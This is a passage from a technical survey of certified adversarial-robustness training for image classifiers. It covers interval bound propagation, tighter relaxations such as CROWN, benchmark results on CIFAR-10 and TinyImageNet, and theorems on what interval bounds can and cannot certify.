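IBP training can also reduce the radius by turning neurons off, because a dead neuron passes on no width while an active one passes on its full radius. Shi and colleagues found that IBP training therefore favours dead neurons, especially when ε rises quickly. A neuron that is dead for an image blocks the gradient from that image to its incoming weights. If it is dead for every image, it contributes nothing to classification and the loss no longer updates those weights.

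Shi and colleagues propose an IBP initialisation that keeps the interval widths steady at the start of training. They also put batch normalisation after every layer, which moves the interval centres towards zero and so leaves more neurons active. While ε is rising, they add two penalties, one for layers whose intervals become much wider than the input intervals, and one for layers where active and dead neurons contribute very unequally to the mean or variance of the centres.

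The table shows average errors over five runs of a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and 160 epochs.

| Training | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|
| IBP without batch normalisation | 57.08% | 69.43% |
| IBP with full batch normalisation | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| plus IBP initialisation only | 54.59% | 67.63% |
| plus both penalties only | 52.45% | 66.34% |
| plus initialisation and both penalties | 51.72% | 65.58% |

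Batch normalisation helped most, and nearly all of its effect on verified error came from adding it after the hidden fully connected layer, where earlier work had omitted it. The initialisation helped only when combined with the penalties. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initialisation alone makes the network's outputs vary too little early on, when training is still close to ordinary training.

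Their best run reached a verified error of 65.03%, compared with 66.62% for an earlier CROWN-IBP network trained for 2,000 epochs with about twenty times the total computation. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, they reached 82.36% in 80 epochs, while the best earlier result was 84.14% in 800 epochs.

### IBP and an exact verifier on the same networks

Gowal and colleagues measured how much precision IBP still loses after training by checking the same networks with a MIP solver.

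| Dataset and ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, MIP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 4.53% | 4.48% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 15.01% | 14.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% |
| SVHN (house numbers), 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% |

On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the solver certified only 16 more of the 10,000 images than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 it certified 48 more at ε = 8/255 but 590 more at 2/255. The real gaps may be larger, because the solver sometimes ran out of time.

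The larger gap at 2/255 fits the formula for the gradient. When ε is small, all the radii start small, so the gradient pushes weights towards zero less strongly and more path products of opposite sign remain. Shi and colleagues note, citing later work, that training for the 68.44% result also included PGD attacks, so the result does not measure the effect of the IBP loss alone.

Verified errors can be similar even when the bounds are loose, because a loose lower bound on an image's margin can still be positive if the true margin is large. The tightness ratio directly measures how tight the bounds are.

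### How much tightness does a robust network need?

Mao and colleagues measured the local tightness ratio of a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 after several kinds of training. The table gives certified accuracy, which is 100% minus the verified error. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training | Ratio at 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ratio at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
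|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

COLT trains the network layer by layer without box bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. SABR runs a PGD attack, then applies IBP to a box of radius λε around the point the attack finds, kept inside the original box. Setting λ = 1 gives IBP training, and λ = 0 gives training on PGD attacks.

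The SABR loss is not sound, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. This does not weaken the final certificates, since a sound verifier still has to check the network on the full box after training.

At both values of ε, clean accuracy falls as the ratio rises. At 2/255, IBP training gives by far the tightest bounds but the fewest certified images. The IBP-R network has a ratio of only 0.033, yet 62.0% of images are certified, so a stronger verifier can prove a network robust even when its box bounds are not tight. The IBP-R network's ratio is still more than thirty times that of the network trained on PGD attacks.

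At 8/255, SABR and IBP have ratios close to 1 and certify about 31% of images, more than COLT or IBP-R. Mao and colleagues found a similar change when they trained a three-layer network at many values of ε. The high tightness from IBP training reduced certified accuracy up to ε = 0.005 and increased it from 0.01 upwards.

Tightness depends more on the size of the box propagated during training than on ε itself. When Mao and colleagues varied ε for three values of λ, the ratio mainly followed the product λε. The gradient formula predicts this because a smaller input box reduces every rⱼ. In a seven-layer network at 2/255, lowering λ from 1 improved both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where the ratio fell below 0.5.

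### Why wider networks do better than deeper ones

Depth affects IBP training differently from ordinary training. Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify, which peaked at seven layers. The tightness ratio fell with depth up to seven layers, then rose in deeper networks. The researchers interpret this rise as a sign that IBP training had to restrict the weights more strongly to keep the bounds usable.

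Widening the network kept raising this share, though by less each time, while the ratio fell slowly. In an untrained network, depth lowers the ratio much faster than width does, so training has to tighten the bounds less in a wide network than in a deep one.

A narrow layer can also enlarge boxes even when it loses no information. Mao and colleagues consider data that vary in only k directions but have many more coordinates. One linear layer can compress the data to k numbers and another can restore them perfectly. If the k directions are random, the two layers multiply IBP's radius by about 2k/π and the radius of the smallest output box by about √(2k/π). For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and 8. If the narrow layer had as many neurons as the data have coordinates, the two layers could copy the input and the box would not grow.

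Wider networks mostly had higher certified accuracy on test images too, but the gains were small. Doubling the width raised certified accuracy from 60.87% to 62.03% for IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and from 34.12% to 34.95% for SABR at 8/255. With IBP at 8/255, certified accuracy fell slightly, from 34.17% to 33.98%, although Mao and colleagues write that width helped in all settings.

### The paradox of certified training

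Training on tighter bounds has often worked worse in practice, which is surprising if loose bounds force a network to give up accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small MNIST network with five kinds of bounds and certified each copy with the bounds used to train it. They measured the tightness of each kind on an ordinary network, as the area under the curve of the share of images certified at each ε.

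| Bounds | Tightness score | Certified accuracy at ε = 0.3 after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Zonotope | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN-IBP here keeps its own bounds throughout training. With the usual gradual switch to IBP's bounds, it often does better than IBP alone.

The hybrid zonotope is never looser than IBP, so it can certify every image that IBP certifies on the same weights. A perfect search over the weights would therefore do at least as well with the hybrid zonotope as with IBP. In practice the hybrid zonotope did worse, so gradient descent must have found worse weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss as a function of the weights, specifically to jumps and what they call sensitivity.

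CROWN's loss can jump because the line that bounds an unstable ReLU from below switches between slope 0 and slope 1. Take the output max(0, x + w) + 1, where w is a weight and x lies in [−1, 1]. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and its lower bound on the output is 1. For w between 0 and 1, it uses slope 1 and the bound is w. If training starts at w = 0.5 and has to lower this bound, it reduces w towards zero. Once w is negative, the bound jumps from about 0 back to 1. The bound is constant there, so its gradient is zero and can't move w back. The hybrid zonotope has similar jumps where a neuron changes from unstable to active, but IBP and the ordinary zonotope have none.

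Sensitivity measures how complicated the bound is as a function of a shift δ in the first-layer weights. The IBP bound is piecewise linear in δ. Zonotopes and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), which has δ in both the numerator and the denominator. Later layers add many such fractions together, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials whose degree can be very high. For two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the formula of Jovanović and colleagues gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

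Each of the four tighter methods has at least one of these faults, and IBP has neither. But the faults do not explain how the tighter methods rank among themselves. CROWN-IBP has both faults but beat the ordinary zonotope, which has only one, in every test. CROWN-IBP also beat IBP once, 41.1% to 40.4%, on a set of clothing images.

In a more controlled test, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. The continuous version widened by a fixed amount, and the discontinuous version by an amount that jumped as the interval's limits changed but never exceeded the fixed one. With a maximum widening of 1, the continuous version reached 80.0% certified accuracy. The discontinuous version had tighter bounds and reached 81.8% when jumps were few, but only 57.0% when they were very frequent. Tightness and continuity therefore both affect certified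 accuracy, and which matters more depends on how often the loss jumps.

They also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one fault often made another worse. None of the repaired versions trained better than IBP.

### Smoothing the loss

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) smooths the loss without changing the bounds. The method replaces the loss at each set of weights with the average loss over normally distributed weights centred there. If the loss does not grow too fast, this average has no jumps and is differentiable everywhere. Too little noise in the weights leaves the bad local minima in place, and too much flattens the good ones.

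The average is too complicated to compute exactly. One method, PGPE, adds random changes to the weights and subtracts the same changes, then compares the two losses. It needs no gradients of the bounds, but it needs many samples. The table shows the certified accuracy of a three-layer convolutional network, checked with an exact verifier.

| Test | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | CROWN, PGPE |
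|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 22.19% |

CROWN trained with PGPE beat IBP trained with ordinary gradients at the smaller ε on each dataset, but not at the larger one. This comparison is less clean because the PGPE runs started from adversarially trained networks. When both methods used PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four tests, although by less than half a percentage point at the larger values of ε.

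The other method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at a few nearby sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster. It isn't guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss when the original loss jumps. In the one-neuron example with a noise level of 0.25, the smoothed limit has slope −1.1 at w = 0, most of it due to the jump. The average of the ordinary slopes is 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

RGS nevertheless worked well. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, CROWN with RGS certified 54.91% of images, compared with 45.36% for IBP and 53.81% for MTL-IBP, which combines IBP with adversarial training. But CROWN with ordinary gradients reached 53.16% on this network, so most of the lead over IBP did not come from smoothing. This result also shows that the paradox does not hold in every setting.

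These experiments support the view that optimisation difficulties limit training with tight relaxations, at least for small ε, but they do not explain why IBP does better at large ε. Balauca and colleagues suggest that certification at large ε needs IBP's stronger restriction on the weights, which would also fit the results of Mao and colleagues at 8/255. Computation time is a further obstacle, as CROWN was too slow to train the standard seven-layer network, on which MTL-IBP certifies 63.24% of images at 2/255.

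### Current results

Most recent methods keep IBP but reduce its influence. MTL-IBP minimises α times the IBP loss plus (1 − α) times the loss under a PGD attack. These methods are hard to compare because each has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and researchers usually report results for only one such trade-off.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* allows IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP 300 trials each per benchmark. For each method it finds the Pareto front, the set of results where neither accuracy can rise unless the other falls. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which replaces MTL-IBP's attack loss with a distillation loss. This loss trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained teacher gives the clean images.

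Both papers use a seven-layer convolutional network and the verifier α,β-CROWN. The table lists clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The comparison paper lists two settings for each of the first four methods, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
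| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

At the smaller values of ε, SABR tends to give the best clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the best certified accuracy among the four equally tuned methods. Both do much better than IBP. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front, and the differences between them are small.

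Part of the progress reported in earlier papers came from poor tuning of the older methods. At 2/255, better settings raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy from 71.52% to 76.78% and its certified accuracy from 53.97% to 59.86%. One important setting was κ, the weight on the clean loss. IBP and CROWN-IBP both did better when κ decreased gradually, a practice that later work had dropped.

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in the table on CIFAR-10, but its lead is only about half a percentage point, and its authors tuned it separately. The retuned MTL-IBP clearly beats it on TinyImageNet. The comparison paper also tuned on the test images, as is common in this field. When it repeated the tuning on CIFAR-10 with images held out from the training set, the results were almost always worse, so published figures probably overstate how well these methods do on new images.

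The gains since 2018 are much larger at small ε. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy has risen from 50.02% for Gowal and colleagues' IBP network to 65.08%, but at 8/255 it has risen only from 32.04% to 35.84%. SortNet, which has no ReLUs and by design limits how far a change in the input can move the output, does better at 8/255 (40.39%) but worse at 2/255 (56.94%).

Better verification could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 8/255 by at most 0.85 percentage points, because the verifier certified 35.84% of the test images and a strong set of attacks failed on 36.69%. AD-CERT is well behind its teacher, which classified 73.55% of clean images correctly, compared with 53.69% for AD-CERT, and withstood the attacks on 41.99%. But the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the first ten test images, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

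## What can box bounds not certify on any network?

At ε = 0.4, the margin of the small network equals 2x₁ − 0.5 throughout the input box, but IBP computes twice the true radius. A different network could compute 2 max(0, x₁) − 0.5, which has the same values in this box, with exact box bounds. The looseness here therefore comes from the weights, but for some other functions it comes from the boxes themselves and no choice of weights removes it completely.

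### Nearly exact bounds are always possible

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which IBP gives accurate bounds on every box in the region. The lower bound is within δ of the smallest value of f on the box, and the upper bound is within δ of the largest. If the box is a single point, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that neural networks can approximate any continuous function.

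The classical theorem alone does not give tight bounds, because two networks can compute the same function and have different box bounds. Take a ramp that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. A network can compute it as a difference,

max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1),

or by nesting one ReLU inside another,

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)).

On [0, 2], IBP gives [−1, 2] for the difference and the exact range, [0, 1], for the nested version. The difference contains x twice, which causes the dependency problem. In the nested version x appears only once, and each ReLU cuts off one end of the interval.

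The proof builds the required network out of such clipped pieces:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2, so that f is its minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. Lay a grid over the region, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, list the boxes of grid cells on which f lies above the slice. For each of these boxes, build a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
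4. Add up the bumps for each slice, clip the sum at 1 and multiply by δ/2.
5. Add the slices to the minimum of f.

Suppose IBP receives an input box B. For a slice well below the values of f on B, one bump covers all of B and contributes exactly 1. The other bumps are never negative, so the clipped sum is exactly 1. For a slice well above those values, every bump is exactly 0. A slice in the middle of the range gets the interval [0, 1], which is correct because f crosses it. Only two slices at each end of the range can cause an error, and each has height δ/2, so each limit is off by at most δ.

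Step 3 needs bumps for large boxes as well as single cells. If B straddled two cells that each had only their own bump, IBP would give both bumps the interval [0, 1], and these intervals would not show that every point in B turns on one of the bumps.

Baader and colleagues illustrate the construction with f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], using five slices and δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], and IBP on the network gives [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is below the maximum of f because the network only approximates f.

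*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to "squashable" activation functions. A network can use such a function t to build a curve that never decreases and levels off at both ends. The sigmoid and tanh already have this shape, and t(1 − t(−x)) produces it for ReLU and softplus. Multiplying the input by a large number makes the curve close to a step, and the proof builds its bumps from these steps.

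The theorem also applies to classifiers. Suppose a classifier is robust in a box around each image in a finite set, and its score never equals the decision threshold in those boxes. Its score then stays at least some distance δ′ > 0 from the threshold there. A network from the theorem with δ < δ′ gives the same labels in the boxes, and IBP proves it robust in each one.

### Finding such a network is hard

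These constructions are far too large to use. Even on a grid with two cells per pixel, each pixel has three possible intervals (the left cell, the right cell or both), so an MNIST image has 3⁷⁸⁴ grid boxes, or about 10³⁷⁴.

Wang and colleagues show that even approximating a network's output range is hard in general. They consider a network with inputs in [0, 1] and one output in [0, 1], and ask for its smallest and largest output, each to within δ. This problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard for every δ below 1/2, so loosening the tolerance doesn't make it gradually easier. Once δ reaches 1/2, answering 1/2 for both is always close enough.

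The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. Each formula is a list of clauses, each containing three variables or negated variables, and it is satisfiable if some assignment makes every clause true. The network's largest output is above 1/2 + δ if the formula is satisfiable and at most 1/2 − δ if it isn't. Estimating that output to within δ is therefore enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

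Unless P = NP, no efficient program can turn every network into an equivalent one with box bounds accurate to within δ, even if the original networks are already robust. If such a program existed, one IBP pass through the new network would solve the hard problem efficiently. This is a worst-case result, though. Certified training doesn't have to convert a given network, so it can produce whichever function is easiest to bound.

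### Three points on a line

The negative results come from Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their main example has three data points on a line, with −2 and 2 labelled negative and 0 labelled positive. The sign of the network's output is the predicted label.

Half the smallest distance between the points is 1, so the complete specification requires the network to have the correct sign on [p − ε, p + ε] for each point p and every ε below 1. The network is completely provable if its IBP bounds on each of these intervals lie strictly on the correct side of zero. Mirman and colleagues prove that no feed-forward ReLU network is completely provable for these points, whatever its depth or width, and with or without convolutions or residual connections.

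Without the demand for a proof by IBP, the task is easy. The function 1 − |x| has the correct sign on all these intervals, and a network with one hidden layer can compute it as

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

On [−ε, ε], both ReLU outputs lie in [0, ε], so IBP gives [1 − 2ε, 1] instead of the exact [1 − ε, 1]. IBP therefore cannot certify the middle point when ε ≥ 0.5. A better network can raise this limit, but by the theorem no network can raise it to 1.

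The key step is to show that if a network outputs v at two or more inputs, IBP's bounds include v on some box strictly inside the one that spans those inputs. The proof goes through the network's operations one at a time, and addition best shows why the claim holds. In |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), the two terms are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). No input produces this midpoint, but IBP's bounds allow it once the input box reaches [−0.5, 0.5].

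The span of a layer's outputs is the smallest box that contains them. Mirman and colleagues prove that any box strictly inside this span is contained in IBP's bounds on some input box strictly inside the original one. Earlier layers therefore cannot prevent IBP's bounds from containing the midpoint.

The impossibility for three points follows from the key step. A completely robust network is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right, so by continuity it outputs 0 at −1. It also outputs 0 at 1. By the key step, IBP's bounds include 0 on some interval strictly between −1 and 1. This interval fits inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1. Widening the input never narrows IBP's bounds, so the bounds on [−ε, ε] also include 0, and IBP cannot prove that the network is robust around the middle point at that ε.

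The abstract of the journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman and colleagues, 2022), states the result more broadly, saying that interval analysis cannot be precise everywhere for non-invertible functions. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the clipped ramp is flat at both ends and so not invertible, yet its nested network has exact bounds on every box. The obstacle arises when a function leaves a value and later returns to it.

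The small network's margin is such a function, since it equals |x₂| − 0.5 when x₁ = 0. No ReLU network that computes this margin for all inputs can have exact box bounds on every box. However, 2 max(0, x₁) − 0.5 gives exact bounds near the input (1, 0).

### The limit for one hidden layer

Mirman and colleagues have a stronger result for networks with a single hidden layer. They place points at distance 2 along a line, with alternating labels, and require that IBP prove the label within a radius α of each point. These regions do not touch if α is below 1. The network must also output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. No network with one hidden layer can meet these conditions for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. This rules out 9 or more points at α = 0.5 and 25 or more at α = 0.1.

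This is because a ReLU, once switched on, stays on at all points further along in the direction it faces. To pass through 1, −1, 1 and so on, the output's slope must repeatedly change from at least 1 to at most −1 and back. Each change takes one or more neurons whose path products together alter the slope by at least 2. In the true output these neurons' slopes cancel, but IBP adds up their absolute values. Some neurons can face left and others right, which splits the total between the two ends of the line. With enough points, the total at one end is still so large that IBP's radius exceeds the distance from the output to zero.

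A second hidden layer removes this limit for every α below 1. The network can then add clipped ramps with alternating signs, one in each gap between neighbouring regions. Every ramp is constant on every region, so IBP computes an output interval of radius zero for each region, however many points there are.

### Why both sets of results hold

The same device almost solves the three-point problem. One ramp rises from 0 to 1 between −1 and −0.99, and another between 0.99 and 1. The output is twice the first ramp minus twice the second, minus 1. It is 1 on [−0.99, 0.99] and −1 to the left of −1 and to the right of 1. Box bounds are exact on these pieces, so IBP certifies each point up to a radius of 0.99. The network has only two neurons in each of two hidden layers.

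Replacing 0.99 with a number closer to 1 lets IBP certify a larger radius. IBP can certify some network for every radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them. The approximation theorem always leaves a small error δ, which is harmless if the score stays further than δ from zero. In the complete specification, the regions of different classes touch and the score must be zero where they meet, so no positive δ is small enough.

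Closing the gap also makes the network steeper. The output above has a slope of 200 between −1 and −0.99, and the slope grows in inverse proportion to the gap.

### Do the impossibility theorems explain the accuracy gap?

When Mirman and colleagues wrote their paper, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified over 95% of the images correctly. They describe their result as a strong negative answer to the question of whether networks exist that IBP can efficiently prove correct, and conclude that it explains the gap between these accuracies.

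The theorems do not show that IBP must fail on standard image benchmarks. These benchmarks require certificates only at a fixed ε, not all the way to the point where two classes meet. At ε = 8/255, the boxes around two images are separate if the images differ by more than 16/255 in at least one of their 3,072 colour values, and two different photographs nearly always do. If this holds for all pairs from different classes, the approximation theorem guarantees that there is a ReLU network that labels every training and test image correctly and for which IBP can certify every one of those labels. The limit for one hidden layer doesn't apply, because the networks used on these benchmarks have several.

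Such a network may still be of little practical use, because it could be extremely large, and it could memorise the images and do badly on new ones. Baader and colleagues infer from their theorem that if training fails to find a certifiable network, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. For accuracy on new images, a third possibility is that the network failed to generalise.

Results from training also suggest that the limits of boxes are not the main cause. Mao and colleagues note that training with IBP usually beats training with tighter bounds, whereas tighter bounds should win if those limits were the main cause. One exception is CROWN with smoothed losses, which did better than IBP at small ε.

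Some of the gap may come from the data rather than from verification. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* attributes part of it to the Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because the classes overlap. Where classes overlap, requiring one label across a whole box lowers accuracy, whichever method computes the bounds.

The impossibility theorems probably matter in a less direct way. Ordinary training produces functions that rise and fall many times, and box bounds are loose on such functions unless the network contains special structures such as clipped ramps. To get tight bounds, gradient descent has to find either these structures or a simpler function. The theorems don't quantify the resulting loss of accuracy, which has to be measured by experiment.

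### Floating-point networks

All these theorems assume exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version for networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic. For any function on [−1, 1]ᵈ, continuous or not, some floating-point network has interval bounds on every box that exactly equal the function's smallest and largest values there, after those values are rounded to floating-point numbers. The theorem covers most activation functions in practical use, including ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid.

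This doesn't contradict the impossibility for three points, because that proof relies on continuity. No floating-point number lies between two neighbouring ones, so the output can jump from −1 to 1 without passing through zero. There is also a largest floating-point radius below 1, so even the complete specification leaves a gap.

The theorem holds even for the identity activation, which leaves its input unchanged. With real numbers, such a network could only compute an affine function. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, rounding allows additions alone to produce a step. For example, adding 2²⁴ to a number and then subtracting it turns 1 into 0 and 1.5 into 2.

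Hwang and colleagues conclude that the expressive power of provably robust floating-point networks has no fundamental limit. But their theorem also shows only that such networks exist, and it assumes a fixed order of additions.

### What tighter relaxations can analyse exactly

CROWN and the triangle relaxation are exact for more functions than IBP is, but they also have limits that no choice of weights removes. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) study functions made of finitely many linear pieces, the functions that ReLU networks compute. For each kind of bound, they ask whether every function in a class can be computed by some network whose bounds are exact on every box. The table gives the answers for functions of one input.

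| Bounds | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | yes | no | no |
| CROWN, lower slope always 0 or always 1 | yes | yes | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | yes | yes | unknown |
| Multi-neuron relaxation | yes | yes | yes |

For a function of one input, IBP can be exact on every box if and only if the function is monotone. The "if" part holds because a sum of clipped ramps can represent any monotone function, and the "only if" part follows from the key step of the impossibility proof.

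Tighter bounds also allow more freedom in choosing the network. Two simple networks compute the convex function |x|, whose exact range on [−1, 1] is [0, 1]. The bounds for each network on this interval are as follows.

| Network for \|x\| | IBP | CROWN, lower slope 0 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) + max(0, −x) | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 2 max(0, x) − x | [−1, 3] | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |

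A convex function with k changes of slope has 2ᵏ networks of this kind, because each ReLU can face left or right. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore produce better networks, if researchers can overcome the optimisation problems.

With two or more inputs, the advantage mostly disappears. No finite ReLU network computes max(x, y) so that the triangle relaxation, or any other method that relaxes each neuron separately, is exact on every box. For example, with the usual formula, y + max(0, x − y), and both inputs in [0, 1], the exact range is [0, 1], but IBP gives [0, 2] and the triangle relaxation gives [0, 1.5]. IBP's rule for max pooling does give the exact range, so the difficulty arises only when the maximum is built out of ReLUs.

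Multi-neuron relaxations can overcome this limitation, but not on every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, study the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation, which encloses each layer in its convex hull (the smallest convex set containing the layer's graph). In their example, the input lies in [−1, 1]² and the hidden layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) include (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over these outputs is 1. But the convex hull contains (1, 1), where the value is 0, so the lower bound is at most 0.

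They prove that this error can be arbitrarily large, and that relaxing any fixed number of layers together does not remove the problem. However, every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces can be computed by some ReLU network on which a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. Adding a polynomial number of neurons to the original network is enough to obtain one.
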